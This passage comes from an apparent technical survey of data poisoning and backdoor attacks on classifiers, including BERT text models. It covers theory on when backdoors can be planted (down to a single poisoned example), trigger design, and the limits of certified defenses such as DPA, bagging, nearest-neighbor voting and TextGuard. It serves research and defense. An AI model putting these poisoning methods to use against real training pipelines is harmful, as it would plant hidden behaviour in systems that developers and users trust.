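Directions in which the data don't vary allow a backdoor that leaves the labels of ordinary inputs unchanged. If the inputs are beads on a wire, a plane that crosses the wire at one point can separate the beads on the left from those on the right. Tilting the plane around that point changes the labels of some points away from the wire without changing the label of any bead. An attacker who controls the tilt can therefore choose a trigger that moves inputs off the wire and onto the wrong side of the plane.

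Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this freedom memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model could label in any combination while still classifying ordinary data correctly. For linear classifiers with *d* features and clean data confined to an *s*-dimensional flat subspace (here *s* is a dimension, not a slice size), the capacity is at least *d* − *s* if a trigger can move inputs in any direction. For the beads, it is at least 2.

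If the capacity for the permitted triggers is zero, no backdoor can succeed in this framework. This happens, for example, when a linear classifier's dividing plane must pass through a fixed point and the clean data fill a solid convex region around that point, because any tilt would change the labels of some ordinary inputs. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole space.

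If the capacity is at least one, a backdoor exists. The number of poisoned examples sufficient to plant it doesn't depend on the size of the clean training set, so the sufficient poisoned fraction approaches zero as that set grows. The proof assumes that the classes are roughly balanced, that a model of the given type can classify all the clean data correctly, and that training finds the model with the fewest errors on the training set.

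The fixed number can still be large. For linear classifiers it is proportional to (*d* + 1)/ε, where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with *d* = 3,072 and ε = 10%, the number is about 31,000 before multiplying by a constant factor. That is more than half of the CIFAR-10 training set.

Manoj and Blum also found that, in one case, the errors left after training can reveal an attack. If a wide margin separates the clean classes and the trigger is smaller than that margin, a linear classifier required to keep the margin can't fit a training set with enough poison in it.

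A trigger in a direction unused by the clean data can also be small. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data lie in a subspace, a trigger pointing out of it can be arbitrarily small. They count an attack as successful if, as the training set grows without limit, the error on triggered inputs stays within a constant factor, however large, of the clean model's error. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a small trigger works well on a real dataset.

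### When one poisoned example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) reduced the required number of poisoned examples to one. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution. The new proof assumes that the attacker knows only the size of the training set, a limit on how large its inputs can be, the range of the model's outputs, and how the developer trains the model. For models that predict numbers, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model.

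The proof relies on the fact that, in a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given example. Clean data therefore have little influence on the model in that direction, and one large enough poisoned example can outweigh them. With high probability, a linear classifier then gives the attacker's label to every clean input to which the trigger is added.

If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data don't use at all, the attack on a linear model is certain to work. The poisoned and clean models also give identical outputs on all clean data, so testing on clean data can't reveal the backdoor. In this case, the required size of the poisoned example doesn't depend on the number of clean examples. In the general case, for a given angle between the poison and the clean data, the size the proof requires grows with the training set because the clean examples'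 small influences can add up.

The result for neural networks needs stronger assumptions. The network must be very wide and have no bias terms (constants added within each layer), and its weights must stay close to their random starting values. The required width increases with a measure of how far the data extend across random directions. The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned example.

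One poisoned example was enough on all seven datasets that Peinemann and colleagues tested, including a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images. The poisoned examples were often much smaller than the proof required. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned input was no larger than the largest clean image, but the trigger was about four times as large as that image. Adding the trigger to a photograph would probably push pixel values outside the range that an image file can store.

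These results are consistent with the certificates because they concern a single undefended model trained on the whole dataset. Under DPA, one inserted example could change only one vote, though a very large trigger might fool even a clean ensemble. Peinemann and colleagues didn't test whether outlier filters would catch their poison. Density filters are good at finding a single example far from all the others, but the researchers suggest that filters may have more trouble with text and video, where reasonable-looking data vary in many directions.

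### Directions that the data barely use

Real data rarely divide neatly into used and unused directions. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied how an attack's outcome depends on how much the data vary in the trigger's direction. Their theory covers linear classifiers on two classes with bell-curve distributions, where the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The attacker adds a trigger to a fixed fraction of one class and changes those examples' labels. The trigger's direction is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes.

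For training with squared error, a trigger of a given size provably does the most damage in the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the clean data there give the classifier little information to counteract the poison. The pattern also appeared in an 18-layer network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

They found that if the trigger stays the same size at test time, strengthening it in the training data raises the attack's success rate up to a point and then lowers it. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small adjustment to fit them. Accuracy on clean data rises at the same time, because the poison interferes less with learning the real classes. This is compatible with the one-example proof, because there the attacker can also enlarge the trigger at test time.

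Before training, a developer could try to remove the directions in which the data vary least. *The poison of dimensionality* reports experiments in which reducing the number of dimensions helped against poisoning. But the developer has to estimate these directions from data that may contain poison, and the poison adds variation along the trigger. If 5% of the examples carry a trigger of size 0.5, they add a variance of about 0.012 in its direction, which can be enough to keep a direction from being removed even if the clean data barely vary along it.

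## Is the limit set by the learning problem or by the defenses?

Both matter, but the learning problem often determines the rough size of the limit. If a model needs *n* clean examples to get an input right, an attacker who can poison about one in *n* training examples can often defeat any defense on that input. Voting defenses come within a constant factor of this limit on some problems, although the constant could be ten or more.

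The limit can still change, because *n* depends on how much prior knowledge a model has apart from the training set. Better image augmentation doubled or tripled DPA's certified radii, and a pretrained network raised bagging's more than tenfold. But certificates that rely on a pretrained network hold only if nobody poisoned that network's own training data.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every defense. Suppose even the most data-efficient learning algorithm needs *n* clean training examples to predict a test input's most likely label with a fixed probability, say 90%. They conjecture that no algorithm trained on *N* examples can tolerate more than on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. With that many insertions and deletions, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed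 could make any algorithm do no better on this input than random guessing.

The conjecture excludes algorithms that ignore their training data. An algorithm that always answers "cat" classifies cats correctly without any examples, and poisoning can't change its answer. The value of *n* also varies by input. Handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 8s, so predictions on 1s should withstand more poison.

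Suppose *n* is 1,000 and 50 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 contains one poisoned example on average, and at least one nearly two-thirds of the time, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 clean examples will usually draw some poisoned ones too. This is only an intuition, because one bad example in 1,000 doesn't always mislead a model, and a defense can use all 50,000 examples instead of one sample.

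### Telling two possible worlds apart

A more careful argument starts from two distributions that the training data might come from. Let *d* be the total variation distance between them.

Suppose 1% of emails mention a certain bank. In one possible world these emails are all spam, and in another they are all legitimate. The other 99% are the same in both worlds, so *d* is 0.01. A spam filter can classify a new email about the bank only if its training data show which world it is in.

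One can pair emails from the two worlds so that the two emails in a pair are identical 99% of the time and differ only in their label 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues use this kind of pairing to prove two things:

- **The filter needs many examples.** Among *n* pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most *nd*. If none differs, the filter sees the same training set in both worlds and has to give the same answer. To answer "spam" 90% of the time in one world and 10% in the other, it needs at least 0.8/*d* = 80 examples. The true number here is about 160.
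- **The attacker needs few changes.** Replacing every email with its partner from the other world changes a fraction *d* of the training set on average, or 500 emails out of 50,000. The result looks exactly like clean data from the other world, so no defense can detect the attack.

In this example, 1/*n* is about 0.6% and the attack changes 1% of the data, so the two are of the same order, as the conjecture requires. But the first result gives only a minimum for *n*. If the filter needed far more than 1/*d* examples, 1/*n* would be far below *d*, and the argument wouldn't show that so little poison is enough.

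### Which cases have a proof

Wang and colleagues prove that the poisoning defenses can tolerate fully matches the limit set by the learning problem in two artificial cases. In one, "bijection uncovering", the learner can already sort inputs into *k* groups but doesn't know which label belongs to which group. To label an input, it needs on the order of *k* examples to see one from the same group. An attacker can swap the labels of two groups, which changes on average 2*N*/*k* of the *N* training examples, or 20% of them with ten groups and 0.2% with 1,000.

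In "instance memorization", there are *m* possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner must have seen the test input in training. This takes on the order of *m* examples. The attacker only has to delete every copy of that input, about *N*/*m* examples.

Their third case has *k* classes with round bell-curve distributions of equal width, where the right answer is the class with the nearest center. The attacker moves examples of the second-nearest class until its center seems nearer. This requires poisoning a fraction of the training data of order Δ/*k*, where Δ is small if the two centers are almost equally far from the input. The researchers prove that the learner needs at least on the order of *k*/Δ clean examples. For close classes, however, the true number grows as *k*/Δ², so the proof does not establish the full number there.

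No general proof appears to have followed. The closest theorem uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is by the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers whose dividing plane passes through the origin, it equals the number of features.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the test input and can replace a fraction η of the training set. If some model of the given type labels all clean data correctly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order η times the VC dimension. Without poison, *N* examples give a guaranteed error of order the VC dimension divided by *N*. So in the worst case, poisoning one example in 1,000 does about as much damage as shrinking the training set to 1,000 clean examples.

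This matches the conjectured limit, but for average error over inputs that the attacker targets one at a time. The lower bound uses data distributions constructed to be hard, so real datasets may tolerate more poisoning. The researchers' algorithm also gives certificates, with radii of about η*N* for most inputs.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* had already given a coarser answer. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than *N*, certified learning remains possible for any type of model that can learn from clean data, again assuming no label noise. For example, a budget of √*N* is 1% of 10,000 examples but 0.01% of 100 million, so the poisoned fraction eventually falls below any fixed 1/*n*. If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, an attacker can in some cases push the error of linear classifiers toward 100%. The conjecture adds an estimate of the fraction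 at which this becomes possible for a given input.

### A coin that breaks the rule

The limit can be much higher than 1/*n* when each example gives little information. Suppose a coin lands on one side 50.5% of the time, and the learner must find out which. The total variation distance between the two possibilities is again 0.01, but the learner needs about 27,000 tosses to be right 95% of the time, because such a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance.

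With a million tosses, the conjecture would put the limit on the order of 1,000,000/27,000, or 37 poisoned tosses. But the favored side leads by about 10,000, so an attacker has to change about 5,000 tosses (0.5% of the data) to overturn a simple majority vote. If the same constant has to work for every problem, the coin is a counterexample to the conjecture.

Voting still works well here, but only with slices much smaller than *n*. With 27,000 tosses per slice, there are 37 votes, so the certificate can cover at most 18 changes. With one toss per slice, each vote is barely better than a guess, but the certificate covers about 5,000 changes.

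*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that telling two distributions apart takes between about 1/*d* and 1/*d*² examples, even when an attacker controls a fraction of them as large as *d*/4. The emails are near the lower end of that range and the coin is near the upper end. For problems of this kind, the tolerable fraction is therefore between the order of 1/*n* and 1/√*n*. For *n* = 10,000, that is between 0.01% and 1%.

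Poison can also make learning slower without making it impossible. In one example, the learner must tell two possible worlds apart, and the best clue is a symbol that appears 0.2% of the time in one and never in the other. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can make the symbol equally common in both. The learner then has to rely on small differences in how often two other symbols appear, which takes roughly 30 times as many examples.

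Smaller slices help in the coin-toss example because the lead shrinks more slowly than the slices do. Photographs seem to behave differently. On CIFAR-10, the lead shrank faster than the slices, so the certificates got worse.

Even the coin is no longer an exception if the learner must also handle nearly fair coins. In a million tosses of a fair coin, changing 1,500 is almost always enough to reverse the majority. An attacker who knows how the next toss will land can then make the majority predict the opposite, so the error approaches 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this kind of weakness when labels are noisy.

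Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that random choices can solve this problem. For the coin, the learner draws about 1/η tosses at random and follows their majority. This sample contains about one poisoned toss, but reversing its majority usually takes about √(1/η) poisoned tosses. The added error is of order √η, and for general models it is of order √(VC dimension × η). No learner can guarantee a smaller error, apart from logarithmic factors.

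Without poison, the added error from *N* noisy examples is of order √(VC dimension/*N*). So the earlier comparison still holds in the worst case, and poisoning one example in 1,000 adds about as much error as training on only 1,000 clean ones. More data doesn't remove the problem, because Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that, for any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the added error stays at this level for infinitely many training set sizes.

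### One input or overall accuracy

An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs usually needs far more poison. Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture can greatly underestimate how much such attackers need, especially if the attackers can only insert examples. They tested the best known attacks on undefended linear SVMs with 3% poison. The error rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling handwritten 6s from 9s, by about 9 points for telling dogs from fish, and by more than 30 points for detecting spam in the Enron emails. They also note that *n* is usually unknown, which makes it hard to calculate a limit from the conjecture.

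In theory, an attacker can choose a set of inputs that make up 5% of the data and flip just over half of their labels. A learner that minimizes training error then gets all of these inputs wrong, so poisoning just over 2.5% of the data can cause an error of 5%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses this idea to prove that poisoning slightly more than ε/2 of the data can force an error of ε.

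If the attacker instead targets one input at a time, the poisoned fraction needed to cause a 5% error is on the order of 5% divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 100, that is 0.05%, ignoring constants. Certified radii apply to individual predictions, so this lower figure is the right comparison.

### How close voting comes to the conjectured limit

Suppose DPA's slices are just large enough for the most data-efficient base model, so *s* = *n*. If the winning class leads by a share *g* of the votes, the certificate covers about *gN*/(2*n*) poisoned examples. The conjectured limit is also a constant times *N*/*n*, so if the conjecture is right, no defense can beat DPA by more than a constant factor. The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation.

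The constant could matter a lot in practice. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per slice, *N*/*s* is 50, while DPA's median radius is 9. A defense with a median radius of 90 would raise the certified fraction from 0.018% to 0.18% and could still be consistent with the conjecture. Theorems don't settle such factors either, since the upper and lower bounds that Chornomaz and colleagues prove differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

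The other uncertainty is the value of *n*, which refers to the best possible learning algorithm, not the 2013 network design in DPA's original tests. Wang and Feizi's rule of thumb for the number of slices uses the *n* of one particular network, so it doesn't limit what a better network could do.

### Learning more from each image

Wang and colleagues tested whether more data-efficient base models lead to stronger certificates. They trained DPA's networks with AutoAugment, a collection of random changes to images, such as rotations and color shifts. The new base models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on German traffic signs.

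The researchers then used more, smaller slices while keeping each base model's accuracy about the same. DPA tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. This fits the formula *gN*/(2*s*), which increases when *s* shrinks and *g* stays the same. Doubling the median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 would give 18 images, or 0.036% of the training set.

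Augmentation may not explain the whole gain, because the new models also trained for three to five times as many passes through the data, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. One of the two CIFAR-10 versions used augmentation settings that their designers had tuned on CIFAR-10, a step that DPA's certificate doesn't cover. But settings tuned on ImageNet worked about as well.

The experiment supports the claim that improving data efficiency can give larger radii. It doesn't test the conjecture's stronger claim that no other kind of defense could do much better.

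### Nearest neighbors

One defense did seem to do better. A nearest-neighbor classifier can take a vote among the labels of the *K* training examples most similar to the test input. An inserted example can push out at most one of these neighbors, so each change shrinks the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning label has *K*ₐ votes and the runner-up has *K*_b, the certified radius is

⌈(*K*ₐ − *K*_b + *t*)/2⌉ − 1,

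where the brackets mean rounding up, and *t* is 1 if the winner would also win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 700 votes for dog and 200 for cat, the radius is at least 249.

The winning class can't have more votes than it has training examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the radius can't exceed 2,500, or 5% of the training set. That limit is far above DPA's ceiling of 0.05% with slices of 1,000 images.

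The difficulty is finding neighbors with the right label. Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images by the directions of the edges in each part of the image. The average radius among correctly classified images was 164, compared with 21 for bagging with 18-layer networks, but accuracy was only 32.7%, compared with 56.6% for bagging.

If the conjecture is right, a defense that clearly beats DPA must use a more data-efficient learner, and DPA should do equally well with that learner as its base model. Wang and colleagues tested this with a classifier that takes a vote among all training images within a fixed distance of the test image, and abstains if there are none. With this classifier as the base model, DPA's certified accuracy was similar to that of the nearest-neighbor defenses.

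This agrees with the conjecture but isn't strong evidence for it. If each slice contained only one image, every base model would either vote for that image's label or abstain. The DPA ensemble would then be the same as a nearest-neighbor vote within that distance.

### Pretrained encoders

Edge directions are a crude way to compare images. Liu and colleagues also used OpenAI's pretrained encoder, whose features replaced the edge directions for nearest neighbors. For bagging, each base model was a single linear layer on top of the fixed encoder. Tiny-ImageNet, the harder of the two datasets in the table, has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

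| Training set | Defense | Accuracy without encoder | Accuracy with encoder | Average radius without encoder | Average radius with encoder | Certified fraction with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bagging | 56.6% | 90.7% | 20.7 | 359 | 0.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbors | 32.7% | 86.5% | 164 | 929 | 1.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Bagging | 7.2% | 62.9% | 0.06 | 19.5 | 0.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Nearest neighbors | 3.8% | 58.3% | 13.2 | 51.6 | 0.05% |

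The radii are averages over correctly classified test images. Adding a small white square to the test images as a trigger hardly changed them. For bagging on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 359 to 357.5.

Bijection uncovering helps explain why Tiny-ImageNet still has much smaller certified fractions. A perfect encoder would group the images by class, and the training labels would only be needed to match each group to its class. The tolerable fraction would then be on the order of one over the number of classes, or 20 times lower with 200 classes than with ten. The measured fractions are about 36 times lower, and the encoder's lower accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet could account for the rest of the difference.

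Every certificate that uses the encoder assumes that the encoder's training data are clean, although Liu and colleagues note that attackers can poison encoders too. The assumption is more reasonable if a developer trains the encoder on vetted data and uses public submissions only for the final classifier, but OpenAI trained its encoder on images and captions from the public internet.

Certifying the encoder as well would bring back the original problem on a larger scale. A developer could split the encoder's 400 million image-caption pairs into 100 slices and train a separate encoder on each. Each encoder would learn from only 4 million pairs, and the vote could tolerate at most 50 poisoned pairs, about 0.00001% of the data.

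## Is text classification harder to certify than image classification?

Text classification is harder to certify in only one respect. Defenses for images can offer larger certificates against attackers who alter each image only slightly. Text has no equivalent of a slight alteration, because inserting or replacing even one word is a large change. But voting defenses such as DPA don't assume that changes are small, and they certify little or nothing when an attacker poisons 1% of the training data, whether the data is text or CIFAR-10 photographs.

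*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gets around this limit by dividing up the words of each text instead of the training examples. Its certificates against backdoors hold at any poisoned fraction, but they cover only triggers of a few words and don't protect against wrong labels.

### A word can't change slightly

A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A defender could therefore add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, as RAB does to pixels. Pei and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee against an attacker who inserts words.

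One difficulty is that inserting a word shifts every word after it. Changing "a warm and funny film" to "a warm and truly funny film" moves the last two words along by one place, so the embeddings change in three positions. The other difficulty is that an attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, the way a pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51. If the attacker can only replace words and the embeddings stay fixed, a proof is possible in principle, because no replacement can move an embedding further than the largest distance between any two words' embeddings. But noise strong enough to hide a change that large would also make ordinary words hard to tell apart.

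Noise fails on images for the same reason when the changes are large, as Rose and Oprea found. So text is no harder to certify than images against an attacker who can submit anything. Images are easier only when every change is small, a case that text doesn't have.

Some kinds of randomness do suit words. *CluCERT* (2025) protects a test text by making many copies, masking some words at random in each, filling the gaps with words of similar meaning, and using the label the classifier gives most often. A simpler version shows why a proof is possible. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being kept in each copy and is otherwise blanked out. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement appears in only 10% of the copies, so the prediction is safe as long as the winning label leads by more than 20 percentage points.

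Protecting a training set by masking words at random is much harder, because the trigger appears in many texts. If each of 58 poisoned texts contains one trigger word, and each word has a 90% chance of being masked, the chance of masking all 58 triggers is 0.9⁵⁸, or about 0.2%, so almost every noisy copy of the training set would still contain the trigger. The defender could train each model on a small random sample to reduce the number of poisoned texts it sees, but then the limits of bagging would apply again.

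Adding noise to gradients, as DP-SGD does, avoids these difficulties because clipping limits the influence of each training example, whether it is a sentence or an image.

### DPA and bagging with 1% poison

Pei and colleagues compared TextGuard with DPA and bagging on three tasks: labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), labeling short texts as toxic or normal (HSOL), and sorting news items into four topics (AG's News). The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. The attacker inserts a one-word trigger into some training texts and gives all of those texts the same target label.

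| Dataset | Training texts | Poisoned texts at 1% | DPA at 1% | Bagging at 1% | TextGuard at 1% | TextGuard at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,920 | 69 | 0% | 0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| HSOL | 5,823 | 58 | 12.4% | 5.2% | 62.3% | 60.1% |
| AG's News | 108,000 | 1,080 | 0% | 0% | 75.9% | 75.0% |

The percentages are certified accuracy. With 10% poison, DPA and bagging certified nothing on any of the three datasets.

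The ceiling of 1/(2*s*) explains part of this. On HSOL, 58 poisoned texts (1% of the data) can each spoil a different slice, so DPA needs at least 116 slices for the clean ones to match the spoiled ones in number. That leaves about 50 texts per slice. AG's News is almost 19 times as large, but 1% of it is 1,080 texts, so DPA needs at least 2,160 slices, which again leaves 50 texts in each. The extra data therefore don't raise the tolerable fraction.

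This arithmetic assumes that each poisoned text spoils only one slice. Under DPA's usual hash function, altering a text can spoil two, and HSOL would then need at least 232 slices of about 25 texts each. Pei and colleagues used 200, so their 12.4% must assume one spoiled slice per text. That assumption is valid if a text's slice depends on something the attacker can't change, such as its position in a fixed list.

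The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though. Pei and colleagues used 200 slices for SST-2 and 3,000 for AG's News, or about 35 texts per slice, which puts the ceiling at about 1.4%. It was therefore possible to pass the 1% test, but only with a very lopsided vote. On SST-2, the winning label needed at least 169 of the 200 votes, and no correctly classified test sentence had that many.

Bagging failed on SST-2 even with much more room for disagreement among the base models. The tests used samples of 10, 20 and 30 texts. With samples of 10, fewer than a tenth of the samples contain any poison, so a lead of about 19 percentage points would be enough in an ideal vote (estimating the vote from 1,000 models requires a somewhat larger lead). Bagging still certified nothing, because the base models had learned too little from ten sentences to agree on the right answer.

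The certified accuracies of zero at 10% poison follow from the settings alone. Ten percent of HSOL is 582 texts, and an attacker needs to poison only about 100 to control a majority of 200 slices. Certifying any prediction at that level would require slices of at most five texts, or random samples of at most six.

### How much of the weakness comes from text?

DPA would fail the same test on CIFAR-10, where poisoning 1% of the training set reaches or exceeds the limit of what DPA can certify at every slice size Levine and Feizi tried. It comes much closer to passing on MNIST, with a median certified radius of 0.85% of the training set. This suggests that the difficulty of the task matters more than whether the data are text or images.

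But the text experiments had two advantages over CIFAR-10, since BERT was pretrained and two of the tasks had only two classes. The training method could be one reason these advantages didn't lead to better results. Pei and colleagues trained TextGuard's classifiers for five passes through the data at a low learning rate. If they trained DPA's base models this way, a model with 35 sentences processed only 175 in total, which may be too few to adapt a large network. Training only a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network worked well for image ensembles and might help with text too.

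BERT does well with larger slices of the training data. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) uses a larger version of SST-2 with 60,614 training examples, including sentence fragments.

| Task | Slices | Examples per slice | Accuracy of one undefended model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 100 | 606 | 95.3% | 87.8% |
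| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 20 | 19,635 | 84.3% | 79.0% |
| Enron, spam | 100 | not reported | 99.4% | 95.5% |

For comparison, DPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.2% with 1,000 images per slice. The larger slices also lower the maximum number of insertions that can be certified. With 100 slices of SST-2, that maximum is 50 texts, or 0.08% of the training set.

Gupta and Krishna measured how well voting resists actual attacks and didn't calculate certificates. On SST-2, an attack using fewer than 300 relabeled texts with a rare trigger word succeeded every time against an undefended model. Its success rate was 16.8% against the 100-slice ensemble and 76.2% against a five-slice ensemble, which was more accurate, at 94.0%.

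They also trained a single classifier on labels averaged from the ensemble's votes. It was slightly better than the ensemble on SST-2, with 88.3% accuracy and a 13.6% attack success rate, and needed much less computation to run. But DPA's proof doesn't apply to it, because one model learns from all the texts, including the poisoned ones.

Nearest-neighbor voting, which gave some of the largest certificates on images, depends on a good measure of similarity. Gupta and Krishna compared texts using a pretrained sentence encoder. With ten neighbors, accuracy was 88.7% on SST-2 and 96.6% on the Enron emails, but only 46.1% on MNLI, where random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. The encoder often failed to find relevant neighbors for pairs of sentences.

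The clearest evidence that discrete data are not the obstacle is *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024), a defense that works on both images and text. It assumes a trusted pretrained model and a handful of labeled examples per class. The model turns each example into a list of features. For each class, the defense measures the test input's distance from every labeled example, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average.

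With five examples per class, the method keeps only the middle distance. An attacker who replaces two of the five can shift this distance only within the range of the clean ones, so a certificate can cover two poisoned examples in every class, or 40% of the labeled data. This holds for both images and text. The researchers tested the method on photographs and on newsgroup posts, using features from Google and OpenAI models for the posts. It outperformed DPA, bagging and nearest-neighbor voting on both.

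The percentage is high because it counts only the labeled examples. With five classes, 40% is ten texts out of 25.

Text's many irrelevant words could still indirectly make certification harder, by increasing the number of examples each base model needs. Those words also made a distance filter do badly on IMDB film reviews.

### Dividing words instead of examples

TextGuard uses a hash function to assign each word in the vocabulary to a group. Suppose there are three groups, and an attacker has inserted the trigger "cf" into a training sentence to make "a warm and cf funny film". The words might divide as follows:

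- Group 1 gets "a", "cf" and "funny".
- Group 2 gets "warm" and "film".
- Group 3 gets "and".

Each fragment becomes a training example with the label of the text it came from. The defender trains three models, one on each group's fragments from all the training texts. To classify a new text, the defender splits it the same way, has each model label the fragment from its group, and takes a vote.

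Because "cf" always goes to group 1, the other two models never receive it during training or testing. The defender also sorts the words in each fragment into a fixed order, so an attacker can't use word order as a trigger.

If the trigger consists of *w* different words, it can reach at most *w* groups. The winning class *c* can therefore lose at most *w* votes, and a rival *c*′ can gain at most *w*. In the notation used for DPA, the prediction stays the same if

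*n*(*c*) − *w* ≥ *n*(*c*′) + *w* + *t*(*c*′) for every rival *c*′,

which means that

*w* ≤ ( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c*′) + *t*(*c*′) ] ) / 2.

This is DPA's formula with trigger words in place of poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned texts doesn't appear in it. The attacker may control the group 1 model by putting "cf" in a few texts, but putting it in every text gains nothing more, because the fragments in groups 2 and 3 stay the same. This is why raising the poisoned fraction from 1% to 10% hardly lowered TextGuard's certified accuracy.

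The method also needs few models. Pei and colleagues used three in their comparison with DPA and bagging. Training them on AG's News took 18 minutes, compared with 7.1 hours for DPA's 3,000 models.

### Short triggers and wrong labels

Three groups can tolerate a trigger of one word, five groups a trigger of two, and seven groups a trigger of three. But more groups leave fewer words for each model. HSOL texts have 14 words on average, so with seven groups a typical fragment has two. DPA has the same tradeoff between the number of votes and the quality of each vote, but its limit is the size of the training set rather than the length of the text.

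The table shows certified accuracy on HSOL with seven groups, for test texts that don't belong to the attacker's target class. In the last three columns, the attacker has also changed some labels to the target class.

| Trigger words | All labels correct | 10% of texts relabeled | 20% relabeled | 30% relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 64.2% | 56.2% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
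| 2 | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 12.3% | 8.2% | 3.5% |

An undefended model got only 0.1% of these texts right when they contained a one-word trigger, so even the weaker certificates are an improvement.

The poisoned fraction matters again when the attacker changes labels. Every fragment carries the label of its text, so a wrong label affects all seven models. TextGuard's certificate, like RAB's, therefore compares the attacked model with one trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger, and guarantees that the trigger adds no further damage. Pei and colleagues chose the texts to relabel at random, and an attacker who chose them carefully might lower accuracy further without affecting the certificate. If all the labels are correct, the certificate compares the attacked model with one trained on clean data, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker puts the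 trigger in every text of the target class.

Wrong labels did much less harm to an undefended model than to TextGuard. The undefended model still classified 95% of trigger-free texts correctly after the attacker had relabeled 30% of the training set, probably because it could learn to associate the wrong labels with the trigger. Most of TextGuard's models are trained on text that doesn't contain the trigger, so they can't distinguish the attacker's labels from ordinary mistakes.

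The "James Bond: No Time to Die" attack had a six-word trigger. Covering six words could take 13 groups, which would leave each model one or two words of a typical SST-2 sentence. TextGuard's proof also assumes that the attacker only inserts trigger words and rearranges the text, so its guarantee doesn't cover the concealed version of that attack, in which the attacker changes more than the trigger.

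Splitting texts works best when a few words are enough to classify them. A classifier that counts the words in SST-2 sentences but ignores their order reached 80.7% accuracy. Pei and colleagues expect TextGuard to perform worse on tasks such as question answering, where context is essential.

### Certified and observed accuracy

Because the trigger spoils the same groups in every test text, Pei and colleagues certify all the test texts together, as Chen and colleagues do for bagging. On HSOL, with two trigger words and correct labels, joint certification raised certified accuracy from 33.3% to 40.0%.

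In tests, TextGuard did far better than its certificates guarantee. The researchers simulated an attacker who relabels 10% of the HSOL texts and picks trigger words from different groups to corrupt as many models as possible. TextGuard kept 92.8%, 83.2% and 76.8% of test texts containing the trigger from being given the attacker's label when the trigger had one, two and three words, compared with certified figures of 56.2%, 32.2% and 12.3%.

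The tested version of TextGuard differed from the certified one, so the gap doesn't show how loose the proof is. The tested version divided only suspicious words among the groups, kept the training words in their original order, and gave every model the whole test text. These changes improve accuracy but invalidate the proof, and they account for much of the observed protection. An attack triggered by the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" succeeded 10.4% of the time against the modified version, but 78.3% of the time when the researchers went back to sorted words and divided test texts.

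Neither version handles every attack well. When an attacker rewrote whole HSOL texts in a particular style and relabeled them, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time against the modified version and 61.4% against an undefended model.

### Noise on the model's parameters

Although words are discrete, a model's parameters are numbers that can be changed by small amounts. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this to defend language models that an attacker may have poisoned during pretraining. The defender adds noise to the parameters during fine-tuning and again at prediction time, and also randomizes the input text, concentrating on the parts where small edits are most likely to change the prediction. To find these parts, the method adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs, and uses a search algorithm to choose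 which alterations to try next.

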